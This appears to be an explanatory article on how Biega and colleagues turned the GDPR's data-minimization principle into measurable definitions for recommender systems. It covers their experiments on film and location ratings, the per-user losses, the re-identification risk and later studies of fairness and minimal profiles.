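# Asia J. Biega on turning the GDPR's data minimization principle into a technical requirement for personalization

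## What the GDPR requires and the paper's two definitions

Data minimization is the rule that an organization may process only as much personal data as its purpose requires. It is one of the basic principles of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. Early guidance on the rule dealt mostly with fixed facts about a person. The UK's data protection regulator, for instance, used the examples of debt collectors who gather names and employers who record blood types. The rule is harder to apply to a service that personalizes its results, because the service can run without personal data but works better with it.

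Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, turned the principle into something an engineer can measure in a personalized service. They studied recommender systems, which are programs that suggest films, products or places. They proposed that data are necessary only to the extent that a stated measure of recommendation quality depends on them, and called this performance-based data minimization. They expressed the idea in two formal definitions and tested them on film and location ratings, where a system could do without most of a user's ratings with a small average loss in recommendation quality.

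Four computer scientists and a legal scholar wrote the paper. Asia J. Biega, Peter Potash and Fernando Diaz worked at Microsoft Research in Montréal, Hal Daumé III at Microsoft Research in New York and the University of Maryland, and Michèle Finck, the legal scholar, at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. They presented the paper in July 2020 at SIGIR, the main annual conference on information retrieval. Biega is now a tenure-track faculty member at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, where she leads the Responsible Computing group. In 2017, she and two co-authors had shown that a system can shuffle search queries and ratings between users' profiles and still personalize well. That result raises the question of how much data each person needs to provide.

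### Purpose limitation and data minimization

Article 5(1) of the GDPR sets out the principles for processing personal data. Point (b), purpose limitation, requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids further processing "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes". Archiving in the public interest, research and statistics count as compatible, subject to safeguards. Point (c), data minimization, requires that the data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 5(2) adds that the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how the data is processed, must be able to demonstrate compliance.

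According to the Article 29 Working Party's *European data protection authorities clarify principle of purpose limitation* (2013), purpose limitation means that the controller must specify a purpose when collecting data, and any later use must be compatible with that purpose. The Working Party, an independent advisory body of national data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission, was interpreting the 1995 directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the directive's requirement that purposes be "specified, explicit and legitimate".

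Whether a piece of data is necessary depends on what it is for, so the Article 29 Working Party treated a properly specified purpose as a precondition for testing adequacy and relevance. If a controller has several purposes, the data must pass these tests for each one separately.

Biega and colleagues break data minimization into three tests. One is adequacy, which means that the data must suffice for the purpose. They call it arguably the most interesting test because it can require an organization to process more data. Leaving data out can make an analysis less accurate, and Article 5 also requires accuracy and fairness. Their cases often involve groups underrepresented in a dataset, for whom a fair result may depend on processing more personal data.

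Relevance means that the data must relate to the purpose. The paper gives the example of an online shop that asks customers for their date of birth to recommend future purchases. A date of birth is unlikely to be relevant unless the recommendations involve astrology. This requirement stops organizations from collecting data just to have them.

Under the last test, limitation to what is necessary, the controller must identify the minimum amount of personal data that fulfils the stated purpose. If less data would give similarly robust results, the surplus probably does not count as necessary under the law. Under Recital 39, in the GDPR's preamble, an organization should likewise process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means. Using anonymous data would be one such means. Biega and colleagues recommend it where possible, but they add that anonymity is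 so hard to achieve in practice that it often cannot replace minimization.

Biega and her coauthors set out to formalize only this necessity test. But their definitions also require quality to stay close to a reference level, so a dataset with too little data for the purpose would fail them. To that extent, the definitions partly cover adequacy too.

### Why film ratings are personal data

The GDPR applies to film ratings only if they are personal data, which it defines broadly as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if somebody could single them out, directly or indirectly, by means that are reasonably likely to be used. A streaming service that keeps ratings under a customer's account can do this, so the ratings are personal data even if they don't include a name. The link is more direct for location ratings,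 because Article 4(1) lists location data among its examples of identifiers.

Film ratings can be personal data even without an account name. Biega and colleagues cite 2008 work by Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who showed that ratings can identify people once somebody links a private dataset to a public one. Biega and colleagues also used their own film data to find, for each user, the smallest set of films that no other user had rated in full. With profiles capped at 100 ratings, that set contained 1.55 films on average. Someone who knew the right one or two films could therefore pick out a person's profile and read the rest of it. The average would probably be higher for a large service, because the sample had only about 2,500 users and people are easier to single out in a small group. Biega and colleagues conclude that much of the data in recommender systems is personal data and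 that the GDPR applies to it within the regulation's geographical scope.

That definition has since come under negotiation. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, wants to keep the existing definition. Keeping it would change nothing for film ratings.

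### "Improving user experience" is too vague

A recommender can work without personal data about the user by showing everyone the most popular films or those with the highest average rating. It collects the user's ratings to improve on those recommendations, and the purpose that first comes to mind is "improving user experience".

In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the regulators in the Article 29 Working Party said that phrases such as "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" will usually not be specific enough without more detail. A purpose has to be detailed enough to show which processing it covers and which it does not. How much detail that takes depends on the context, and the regulators warned that long legalistic descriptions can be counterproductive. Biega and colleagues accept the point about vagueness and conclude that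 it is uncertain whether "personalization" can be a purpose under the GDPR at all.

The vagueness also makes the necessity test unworkable. If the purpose is to supply a list of films, no personal rating is necessary, because a list of popular titles will do. If the purpose is to supply the best possible recommendations, every rating that improves the list even slightly is necessary, and data minimization excludes almost nothing. Any usable reading has to fall between these two, so it has to specify how good the recommendations must be.

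Biega and colleagues therefore tie the purpose to a performance metric. The controller chooses a measure of recommendation quality and a tolerable loss, and can then test how much data it needs to stay within that loss. This also suits Article 5(2), since the controller could show a regulator the measurements.

A metric does not meet every requirement for a purpose, though. The Working Party also wanted purposes to be explicit, meaning that the people whose data are used should understand them as the controller does, and few film viewers would learn much from a target stated as a prediction error. It insisted that necessity be judged against the purpose a controller actually pursues, which may differ from the one it states. A company that reports the accuracy of its predictions while tuning its system to keep people watching would be minimizing data for the wrong goal. Biega and Finck discussed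 these questions, which are both legal and technical, at length in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021).

### How a recommender uses ratings, and how to score it

The recommenders in the paper predict how a user would rate films. The user's existing ratings form the user profile. The system uses this profile and many other people's ratings to estimate the user's rating for each film the user hasn't rated, then recommends the films with the highest estimates. A simple method is to find people whose past ratings resemble the user's and average their ratings of the film in question. Similar people are harder to find when the profile contains fewer ratings.

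To test such a system, researchers hide some of a user's ratings, have the system predict them, and compare the predictions with the actual ratings. Biega and colleagues score this comparison in two ways.

RMSE, or root mean squared error, is the typical gap between predicted and true ratings. It is the square root of the average squared error across films. Suppose a user gave three films 4, 3 and 5 stars and the system predicted 3.5, 3 and 4. The errors are 0.5, 0 and 1, the average of their squares is about 0.42, and the RMSE is about 0.65. A lower RMSE means more accurate predictions. Because the errors are squared, one large miss counts for more than several small ones. RMSE also gives every hidden film equal weight, as if the user were going to watch them all.

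People mostly look at the top of a list, so NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain) scores only the first ten films when the system ranks them by predicted rating. Each of the ten adds to a total according to how much the user actually liked it, and the amount shrinks with the logarithm of its position. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives a score of at most 1, and higher is better.

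In a common version of the formula, a film's credit is its true rating divided by log₂(position + 1). Suppose a user rates three films 5, 4 and 2. In the right order, their credits add up to 5 + 2.52 + 1 = 8.52, which gives a score of 1. If the system swaps the top two, the total is 4 + 3.15 + 1 = 8.15, and the score falls to 0.96. Even the reversed order scores 0.82. Differences of a few hundredths can therefore reflect visible changes in a list, which matters when choosing how much loss to tolerate.

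The two scores can lead to different judgments of the same system. A system that predicts every rating half a star too low has an RMSE of 0.5 but a perfect NDCG@10, because it still ranks the items in the right order.

### The two definitions

U is the set of users whose data the system has to minimize. Iᵤ is the set of items that user u has rated, and Ĩᵤ is the subset that the system may use. The system's predictions are r̃′ᵤ when it uses all of u's ratings and r̃ᵤ when it uses only the permitted ones. σ is the quality score, and λ is the threshold, the largest loss of quality that the definition allows.

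Global data minimization takes the smallest k for which both of these conditions hold:

- |Ĩᵤ| = k for every user u in U
- E[σ(r̃′ᵤ)] − E[σ(r̃ᵤ)] ≤ λ, where E is the average over the users in U

The system uses the same number of ratings from everyone, the smallest number that keeps the average loss of quality within the threshold. Biega and colleagues note that this fits standard practice in machine learning, where developers train a model to make its average error small.

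Per-user data minimization keeps the first condition and changes the second:

- |Ĩᵤ| = k for every user u in U
- σ(r̃′ᵤ) − σ(r̃ᵤ) ≤ λ for every user u in U

Under the per-user definition, everyone also supplies the same number of ratings, k, but k must keep each person's own loss within the threshold λ. If every individual loss is at most λ, so is the average loss, so any k that satisfies the per-user definition also satisfies the global one. For the same threshold, per-user data minimization therefore needs at least as many ratings as global data minimization.

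Both inequalities, as printed, suit a score such as NDCG@10, where higher is better. They subtract the quality with reduced data from the quality with full data, so harm appears as a positive number. With RMSE, where lower is better, harm appears as a negative number. If minimization raises a user's error from 0.90 to 1.10, the printed formula gives 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20, which is below any positive threshold, and worse recommendations pass more easily. For RMSE, the subtraction should be reversed, so that the condition is σ(r̃ᵤ) − σ(r̃′ᵤ) ≤ λ. This notation error does not affect the experiments, in which Biega and colleagues treat a rise in RMSE as a loss.

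A more substantial mismatch is between the per-user formula and the way they describe it. They call it equivalent to a performance target for the minimum across all users, and their conclusions mention "per-user minimum performance". These descriptions suggest that every user's performance must reach a set minimum, but the formula compares each user's result with that same user's result on full data. If the threshold were 0.03 and the minimum 0.70, a drop from 0.95 to 0.85 would violate the definition even though the user is still far above the minimum. A drop from 0.40 to 0.38 would satisfy it, even though that user was far below the minimum from the start. Per-user data minimization protects people from losing much through minimization, but it doesn't require better service for those the system already served badly.

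Neither definition sets a value for λ, nor does the GDPR. Both definitions fix how many ratings the system may use but leave the selection to a minimization strategy, which might choose ratings at random or take the most recent. The resulting k also depends on the recommender, so a company whose algorithm needs long profiles could justify collecting more than a competitor. k applies only to the users in U and does not count what the system has learned from other people's ratings. In practice k is a maximum, since someone with five ratings cannot supply seven.

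### An example with three users

An invented example shows how much the two definitions can differ. Three users, A, B and C, receive recommendations, and a higher score is better. The threshold λ is 0.03, and the system may use 3, 7 or 15 ratings from each user.

| | All ratings | k = 3 | k = 7 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for A | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Quality for B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
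| Quality for C | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Average quality | 0.780 | 0.720 | 0.753 | 0.773 |
| Loss in the average | – | 0.060 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| Largest loss for one user | – | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

With three ratings each, the average falls by 0.060, twice the threshold, so k = 3 fails under both definitions. With seven, the average falls by about 0.027, which is within the threshold, so k = 7 is the smallest of the three values that meets global data minimization. It fails per-user data minimization because C loses 0.08, which exceeds the threshold, although A and B lose nothing. At k = 15, C's loss shrinks to 0.02, and k = 15 is the smallest of the three values that passes the per-user definition.

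Under the stricter definition, A and B have to hand over twelve ratings that barely improve their own recommendations, because k is the same for everyone. Each of them would lose only 0.01 with three ratings.

The global definition protects C less as the service gains users. If only C loses anything, the average loss is C's loss divided by the number of users, so C may lose up to λ times that number. With three users the limit is 0.09, slightly more than C's loss of 0.08. With 26 users it is 0.78, more than C's entire original score of 0.76, so at that size or larger, C's recommendations could become worthless and the system would still satisfy global data minimization.

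## How much data could be withheld at little average cost

Biega and colleagues tested their definitions by giving two recommenders fewer and fewer of a person's ratings and measuring how much worse the predictions became. The average loss was often small, but it depended heavily on the recommender, the choice of ratings and the metric.

### The experiment

Most of the figures come from MovieLens 20M, a public collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars. Biega and colleagues kept only users with at least 45 ratings and sampled about 2,500 of them, who had given 170,000 ratings to 20,000 films, with a median of 59 ratings per user. The researchers checked their results using about 2,200 people's ratings of places, from a dataset called Google Location.

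The experiment simulates a company that already holds plenty of data, either from its own early users or from a market without a data minimization rule. A random 70% of the sample represented these users, and the recommender could use all their ratings. The other 30%, about 750 people, were the users whose data would be minimized. Biega and colleagues hid 30% of each of these people's ratings for testing. They then gave the recommender 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 of the remaining ratings and compared the results with those from using all the remaining ratings.

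They report that these limits withheld 99%, 96%, 90%, 79% and 6% of the data on average. The percentages appear to be shares of the whole profile, which averaged 69.5 ratings, including those hidden for testing. The recommender is never given the hidden ratings, even without minimization, so it could have used only about 49 per person. Of those usable ratings, a limit of seven withheld about 86%, and a limit of 15 about 69%.

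### How kNN and SVD predict a rating

kNN (k-nearest neighbors) predicts a user's rating of a film from the ratings of the 30 people most similar to the user among those who have rated the film. It averages their ratings, giving more weight to people who are more similar. The similarity between two people is 1/(d + 1), where d is the average squared difference between their ratings of the films both have rated. Two people who always agree therefore have a similarity of 1, and two who always differ by two stars have a similarity of 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. If a neighbor with similarity 1 gave the film five stars and one with similarity 0.2 gave it two, the prediction from these two would be (1 × 5 + 0.2 × 2)/1.2 = 4.5.

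The system uses the user's own ratings only to find neighbors. If it has just one rating, everyone who gave that film the same score looks like a perfect match, so the choice of neighbors becomes much noisier.

SVD, named after singular value decomposition, adds up four parts:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + qᵢ·pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user bias bᵤ is how far above or below average the user tends to rate, and the item bias bᵢ is how far above or below average the film tends to be rated. The system also learns 30 numbers for each film, qᵢ, and 30 for each user, pᵤ. The product of qᵢ and pᵤ measures how well the film matches the user's taste. With an average of 3.5, a generous user (+0.3), a weak film (−0.5) and a good match (+0.2), the predicted rating is 3.5.

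Only bᵤ and pᵤ depend mainly on the user's own ratings. SVD learns the other parameters almost entirely from other people's ratings, so it can make a reasonable prediction for a user with few ratings.

### Choosing which ratings to show

Biega and colleagues compared seven minimization strategies. The simplest picks ratings at random, which tends to preserve the mix in a profile, so someone who mostly rates comedies will mostly have comedies left. Three others keep the user's most recent, highest or lowest ratings. The last three rely on data from the 70% of users with full profiles. One of these, "most watched", keeps ratings of the films that the most people have rated, and another, "highest variance", keeps ratings of the films on which ratings differ most.

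"Most characteristic" represents each film as a list with a 1 for everyone who has rated it and a 0 for everyone else. It averages these lists and selects the user's films whose lists are closest to the average. The name is misleading because the strategy favors obscure films. A typical person has rated about 70 of the 20,000 films, so the entries in the average list are around 0.0035, and the closest lists are those with the fewest 1s. Biega and colleagues also believed that a film's score on this measure fell as its number of ratings rose.

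Biega and colleagues decided against a greedy search, which would build a profile by repeatedly adding the most useful rating. It would have to rerun the recommender for every candidate rating, and the mathematical conditions that guarantee good results from such a search may not hold for recommendation quality.

### Average results

With random selection, the averages over all minimizing users were:

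| Ratings shown | kNN, RMSE | kNN, NDCG@10 | SVD, RMSE | SVD, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.062 | 0.681 | 0.876 | 0.793 |
| 3 | 1.051 | 0.721 | 0.861 | 0.793 |
| 7 | 1.013 | 0.743 | 0.843 | 0.794 |
| 15 | 0.963 | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.793 |
| 100 | 0.915 | 0.777 | 0.818 | 0.795 |
| All | 0.915 | 0.777 | 0.818 | 0.793 |

In their conclusion, Biega and colleagues write that a system can in some cases withhold 90% of the data for an RMSE loss "as low as 0.025". This figure comes from SVD, whose RMSE rises from 0.818 to 0.843 when it uses only seven ratings. Withholding the same amount of data from kNN raises RMSE by 0.098, almost four times as much.

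A better choice of ratings halves the kNN loss. With seven of the user's most widely watched films, RMSE is 0.966, probably because many other people have seen those films, which makes neighbors easier to find. With seven "most characteristic" films, RMSE is 1.073, worse than with a single random rating, because few other people have rated those films and so they help little in finding neighbors.

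SVD's predictions at first become less accurate as it receives more of a user's favorite films. Its RMSE rises from 0.886 with one favorite to 0.974 with seven and 0.999 with 15, and recovers to 0.820 only at a limit of 100, when the system receives nearly the whole profile. Using the lowest-rated films instead produces an even higher RMSE of 1.036 at 15. Biega and colleagues suggest that ratings from one end of a person's taste leave some of the 30 taste factors without relevant information, and that each additional favorite skews the profile more.

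The user bias probably contributes as well. If the system receives only five-star ratings, it learns a high bias for that user and predicts high ratings for everything. More five-star ratings strengthen the effect. This would explain why NDCG@10, which ignores such uniform errors, stays at 0.793 or 0.794 as the number of favorites increases from one to 15. kNN has no user bias and uses favorites only to find similar people. Favorites do this slightly better than random ratings, with an RMSE of 1.000 against 1.013 at seven ratings.

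These choices change how much data global data minimization permits. Suppose the score is NDCG@10 and the threshold is a loss of 0.03. With random ratings, kNN loses 0.034 at seven ratings and 0.015 at 15, so 15 is the smallest tested number that passes. Seven are enough if the ratings are of the most-watched films, and one is enough with SVD.

On the Google Location data, the strategies followed the same trends, but kNN was about as robust to minimization as SVD. Biega and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of items, 150,000 instead of 20,000. People's ratings overlap less, so removing some of them is less likely to change who is similar to whom. SVD's advantage on films may therefore not apply to other services.

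### Is the loss really small?

Biega and colleagues consider minimization feasible if the loss is either statistically insignificant or minimal. For RMSE, every loss up to 15 ratings is statistically significant, for both recommenders and all seven strategies. Feasibility by this measure therefore depends on the losses being minimal, but they set no limit for what counts as minimal. They note that the losses are small compared with the differences in error between users. But errors would differ between users even without minimization, because some people's tastes are harder to predict, so this comparison shows little about how much accuracy is lost through minimization.

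Comparing the loss with the improvement from a person's full history is more informative. SVD's RMSE falls by 0.058 when it uses all of a person's ratings instead of one random rating. Stopping at seven ratings loses 0.025 of this improvement, or 43%. For kNN, the loss is 0.098 out of 0.147, or two thirds. The losses look small in absolute terms because even the full history improves RMSE only a little. Biega and colleagues warn against reading too much into RMSE, because 61% of the ratings in the full-data group are 3, 3.5 or 4. A system that guessed 3.5 every time would be within half a star on all of those.

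The choice of recommender affects recommendation quality more than the amount of user history does. SVD with one random rating per minimizing user scores better than kNN with all their ratings, on both RMSE (0.876 against 0.915) and NDCG@10 (0.793 against 0.777). Yet under the paper's definitions, a company that uses kNN could justify asking for 15 ratings. A regulator could cite Recital 39 and object that the company has other means, since a different algorithm would do better with one rating.

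SVD's NDCG@10 hardly changes when users' histories are minimized, staying between 0.790 and 0.795 across all strategies and limits. Biega and colleagues partly attribute this to their protocol, which added minimizing users to the data one at a time, so the table of ratings from which SVD learned differed from the full version in only one row. They also ran SVD without the average and the bias terms and found that minimization then reduced quality more, which suggests that these terms preserve much of the quality.

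Another reason lies in the formula for SVD, where μ and bᵤ add the same amount to every film for any one user, so the order depends only on a film's general reputation, bᵢ, and its match with the user's taste. If more ratings don't improve the order, the taste match must be adding almost nothing to it, and users probably got lists sorted largely by reputation. The test was also lenient. The system ranked only the films that the user had rated and the researchers had hidden, about 20 on average, so around half of them made the top ten in any order. The flat score is therefore weak evidence that people could hide their histories from a system that personalizes its rankings more strongly.

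The 90% figure also applies only to the minimizing users. The other 70% supplied all their ratings, so the system lacked only about 27% of the ratings in the sample. SVD added the minimizing users one at a time, so its results show what happens when one person withholds ratings and around 1,750 others do not. Biega and colleagues cite work by Hongyi Wen and colleagues, who found that matrix factorization withstands such limits especially well when few users impose them. Martha Larson and her co-authors had already urged researchers to measure how much training data a recommender needs in total, which this experiment does not do.

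### Later tests of small profiles

In *Legal but Unfair*, Bufi, Paparella and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment without the full-data users. They used the same strategies and limits, but trained the recommenders only on the cut-down profiles of about 750 people. The recommenders then ranked every item a user had not yet rated. With seven random ratings per person from a smaller MovieLens collection, NDCG@10 fell by 78% for kNN and 83% for a matrix-factorization method. Choosing ratings of the most frequently rated films instead reduced the kNN loss to 36%. On Ambar, a music dataset, kNN's score fell by 57% with seven random ratings but only 13% with 15.

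Bufi and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show how much of the drop comes from the missing full-data users. Their MovieLens users also had longer profiles, with a median of 137 ratings, so a limit of seven removed more ratings. The results do show that the small losses reported in 2020 depended on a favorable setup.

Rendle and Zhang, in *On Reducing User Interaction Data for Personalization* (2023), had more success with the kind of search that Biega and colleagues avoided. They used records of what people had chosen, such as films watched, and achieved high-quality recommendations on standard benchmarks with fewer than ten items per user. As Leysen, Favier and Goethals describe it in *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), the method starts with an empty profile and repeatedly adds whichever item from the user's history most improves the ranking, until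 it reaches a limit that is the same for everyone. A broader version keeps several promising profiles at each step. The method uses the ranking that the recommender produces from the full history as a stand-in for the user's real preferences.

A few well-chosen items can thus replace a long history, but the system needs that history to choose them. Leysen and colleagues found that far less data could be removed when nearly all the quality had to be kept.

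Newer recommenders still benefit from more data. In *Reasoning to Rank* (2026), a recommender built on a large language model ranked items steadily better as it was given more of a user's last 20 interactions. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long Term User Interest Via Personalization* (2026) reports that two other systems improved steadily as histories grew from 128 to 2,000 interactions. In *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026), a model of long histories improved click predictions by 18% for users with about 1,200 recorded events and by 13% for those with about 550. But the users with more events were registered and the others were anonymous, so history length may not explain the whole difference.

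The gains from very long histories are small. *ECHO* (2026) reports that a system for histories of up to 100,000 events raised the time people spent in two apps from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, by 0.24% and 0.37% compared with systems that already used long histories. In *KuaFu* (2026), an online seller's sales rose by 1.37% after it extended its profiles from one year of behavior to two, but it also began updating them weekly instead of monthly. With a threshold of 2%, none of this extra data would count as necessary. However, time in an app and sales are different goals from good recommendations, and a company may still want the data for the revenue.

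### What removing ratings protects

Withholding ratings can protect people by making them harder to identify and by leaving less to find out about them. To test the first effect, Biega and colleagues applied their count of the films needed to single out a user to the cut-down profiles from each strategy. A higher number means that the user is harder to identify.

| Strategy | 100 ratings | 15 ratings | 7 ratings | 3 ratings |
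|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most watched | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.28 |
| Highest variance | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| Random | 1.55 | 1.76 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Most favorite | 1.55 | 1.79 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Most characteristic | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Least favorite | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| Most recent | 1.55 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.91 |

About two films are enough to identify a user in nearly every case. Cutting a profile from 100 random ratings to three raises the average number needed only from 1.55 to 2.02. The most-watched films offer the best protection because many people share them, and kNN also produced some of its best results with them.

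The paper's text contradicts the table on one point. Biega and colleagues write that the most recent ratings make users least identifiable, and suggest this is because many people rate the same new releases. But on the paper's scale, lower numbers mean users are easier to identify, and this strategy has the lowest numbers in the table at three and seven ratings and ties for the lowest at 15.

Minimization protects people more by limiting what a profile reveals than by making it harder to find. Someone who already knows two of the films in a person's profile learns of one more if the profile lists three films, and 98 more if it lists 100. Finding a cut-down profile therefore does less harm, even if it is almost as easy to find.

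The amount of data is a poor guide to the risk in other settings too. In *SoK*, a survey of data minimization in machine learning, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) describe the number of sensitive items someone can access as a naive measure, because it ignores how much one item reveals about another. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, used simulated attacks to test the problem. They removed individual values from classification data, including bank records and images of handwritten digits, while limiting the loss of accuracy. On the bank data, keeping 18.75% of the values reduced accuracy by only 2%.

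In the re-identification attack Ganesh and colleagues tested, the attacker has a person's original record and tries to find its cut-down version. The risk score is 1 if the right record always comes first in the attacker's list of matches, and roughly 0.5 if it ranks second on average. For the digits, the score stayed close to 1 under most methods even with only about 20% of the data left. For the bank data, the pattern was similar but weaker. In a separate attack, they estimated the missing values from statistics of similar public data, and the risk remained significant even in the smallest datasets. However, an attacker who starts with the full record is unusually well informed, and neither dataset contains recommendations.

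Deleting whole records at random reduced the re-identification risk roughly in proportion to the amount of data removed, because a deleted record cannot be re-identified. But Staab and colleagues point out that this leaves the people in the remaining records exposed.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that there is no single necessary set of data. They ran one method five times on the bank data, removing 75% of the values each time, and any two runs shared at most about a quarter of the values they kept. Since different sets can serve the purpose, a company can choose one that exposes people less. When Ganesh and colleagues prioritized removing the most distinctive features of the digits data, they cut re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy.

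## Why the loss falls unevenly on users

The losses are small on average, but individual users see large changes. Biega and colleagues found that when a recommender uses fewer ratings, the overall spread of errors stays much the same, although the users with small errors are often different people.

### How errors can swap places

In an invented example of how this can happen, three users, D, E and F, receive predictions based first on all their ratings and then on a few.

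| | RMSE, all ratings | RMSE, few ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.7 | 1.1 | +0.4 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| F | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Minimization made the predictions for D much worse and improved those for E and F. A sorted list or an average would not show this, because both columns contain the same three errors. The result therefore satisfies global data minimization at any threshold, but it fails per-user data minimization at any threshold below 0.4.

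Biega and colleagues plotted the same results in two ways. In the first plot, they sorted users by error separately for each number of ratings, so the same position on the axis can represent different people in different curves. The curves have similar shapes and rise as the number of ratings falls. In the second plot, which covers kNN with random ratings, every user keeps the position set by their full-data error. This plot shows losses for individuals that Biega and colleagues call substantial. They found such losses with every strategy and both recommenders, though the losses varied less with SVD.

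Biega and colleagues don't report how many users lost more than a given amount, or which k would satisfy the per-user definition on their data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much more data it would take to protect everyone.

### Which users lose most

Biega and colleagues used linear regression to test whether six traits of a user could predict the loss, which was the RMSE with three or 15 of the user's ratings minus the RMSE with all the user's ratings. The traits were the number of ratings, the average rating, the popularity of the films, the number of genres, and the average similarity to all full-data users and to the 30 most similar ones. R² ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in losses that the traits together explain.

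For kNN with three ratings, the traits explained the most variation when it received the most recent ratings, but even then only about 10% (R² = 0.102). They explained even less with 15 ratings. They explained more for SVD with three ratings when it received only a user's favorite films (R² = 0.396) or least favorite films (R² = 0.364).

Rating habits probably account for much of that difference. When SVD received only favorites, people who rate harshly lost more. Biega and colleagues suggest that a harsh rater's favorites look like neutral films next to other people's scores. Suppose a harsh rater averages 2.5 stars and gives favorites 4, close to the overall average of 3.5. From the favorites alone, this person seems to average 4, so predictions come out up to 1.5 stars too high. A generous rater who averages 4.3 and gives favorites 5 seems to average 5, an error of only 0.7. When SVD received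 only the least favorite films, generous raters lost more. With random ratings, the effect was weaker and similar for both groups.

When kNN used randomly chosen ratings, the losses varied more among users with smaller profiles. Biega and colleagues suspect that a small profile is more likely to misrepresent a person's taste. The losses also varied more among users who resembled few others. These users may depend on a few particular ratings to be matched with suitable neighbors, while users with common tastes will probably be matched well whichever ratings remain.

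With kNN, people with small profiles or unusual tastes were more likely to lose a lot, but also more likely to lose little or even gain. A linear regression detects traits that shift the loss in one direction, so it would largely miss these differences in spread. This may be one reason R² was so low.

### The claim about underserved users

Biega and colleagues also compared each user's loss with the user's error (RMSE) on full data, again for kNN with random ratings. They write that lower full-data RMSE tends to go with larger losses, "suggesting that users who are underserved by a system will be harmed the most". But a low RMSE means accurate predictions, so the users with the largest losses would tend to be the best served. Either they described the plot wrongly or they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

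Their other results suggest that the description is right and the conclusion wrong. Let X be a user's error with full data and Y the error after minimization, so that the loss is Y − X. If X and Y have the same standard deviation s across users and a correlation of ρ, then

Cov(Y − X, X) = ρs² − s² = −(1 − ρ)s²

This is negative unless ρ is exactly 1. So when the spread of errors stays the same and users change places, those with low full-data errors must tend to lose more. In the example above, D had the best predictions and lost the most. Biega and colleagues report both a similar spread and users changing places, so one should expect the pattern they describe.

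The experiment therefore does not support the claim that underserved users lose most. Well-served users may lose more accuracy because theirs depended partly on ratings the system no longer has. They can lose the most and still get better recommendations than everyone else. If the pattern holds, the users whose losses require a larger k under the per-user definition will often be those the system served best.

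### How much of the variation is noise

Some of the individual losses may be due to chance. The test covered only about 20 hidden ratings per person on average, and 13 or 14 for someone with the minimum of 45 ratings, so a single film can noticeably change a user's result. For example, if a user has an RMSE of 0.915 over 20 test ratings and minimization raises the error on one film from half a star to two stars, the RMSE rises to 1.012. That increase of about 0.10 is as large as kNN's average loss when it receives seven random ratings.

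The comparison removes some of the noise because each user has the same test ratings before and after minimization. A film that is hard to predict in both cases raises both errors, so much of its effect cancels out. But the loss could still change with a different set of test films or a different random choice of which ratings to keep. Small profiles have fewer test ratings, so noise could also explain part of why their losses vary more. Noise would also lower R², because user traits can't predict random variation.

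Leysen and colleagues make the same point about held-out data in general. It gives a good estimate of quality when averaged over many users, but is not guaranteed to do so for one person. One way to check for lasting differences between users would be to split each user's test ratings in half and see whether people who lose on one half also lose on the other. Biega and colleagues report no such check, so the size of these differences remains uncertain.

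### Whether minorities must give more data

Biega and colleagues call it "plausible" that minimization hurts marginalized groups, especially if they make up a minority of the data. A system can serve the majority well from a few ratings because it has data on many similar people. Members of a minority would have to provide more data for comparable service, which would leave them with less data protection.

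The possible harm to minority groups is a conjecture, because the experiment did not compare demographic groups. Its closest result is that losses varied more for users who resembled few others. Later papers have sometimes treated the conjecture as a finding. *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Sonboli and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes the possible harm in its list of what the 2020 paper showed.

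Nasim Sonboli, a computer scientist who has studied the question in several projects, began with a similar hypothesis. Sonboli, in *Data Minimization Could Increase Unfairness!*, a research poster, predicted that unbalanced data would make minimization less fair to some users. Sonboli, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The trade-off between data minimization and fairness in collaborative filtering*, tested this with Biega as a co-author. They used ratings from 4,331 men and 1,709 women in the MovieLens-1M dataset and trained SVD on a growing share of them. In each round, the system asked every user about ten more films and received the ratings that the user had given. With randomly chosen films, the results were:

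| Rounds | RMSE, women | RMSE, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.048 | 1.031 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.031 |
| 200 | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.036 |
| 300 | 0.906 | 0.864 | 0.042 |

Women received less accurate predictions than men throughout. In Sonboli and colleagues' figures, the gap is smallest when the system has the least data, although they conclude that minimization widened it. More data improves predictions for both groups, but it helps men more. The gap also grows with more data under the other strategies, and it never exceeds 0.042 under any of them.

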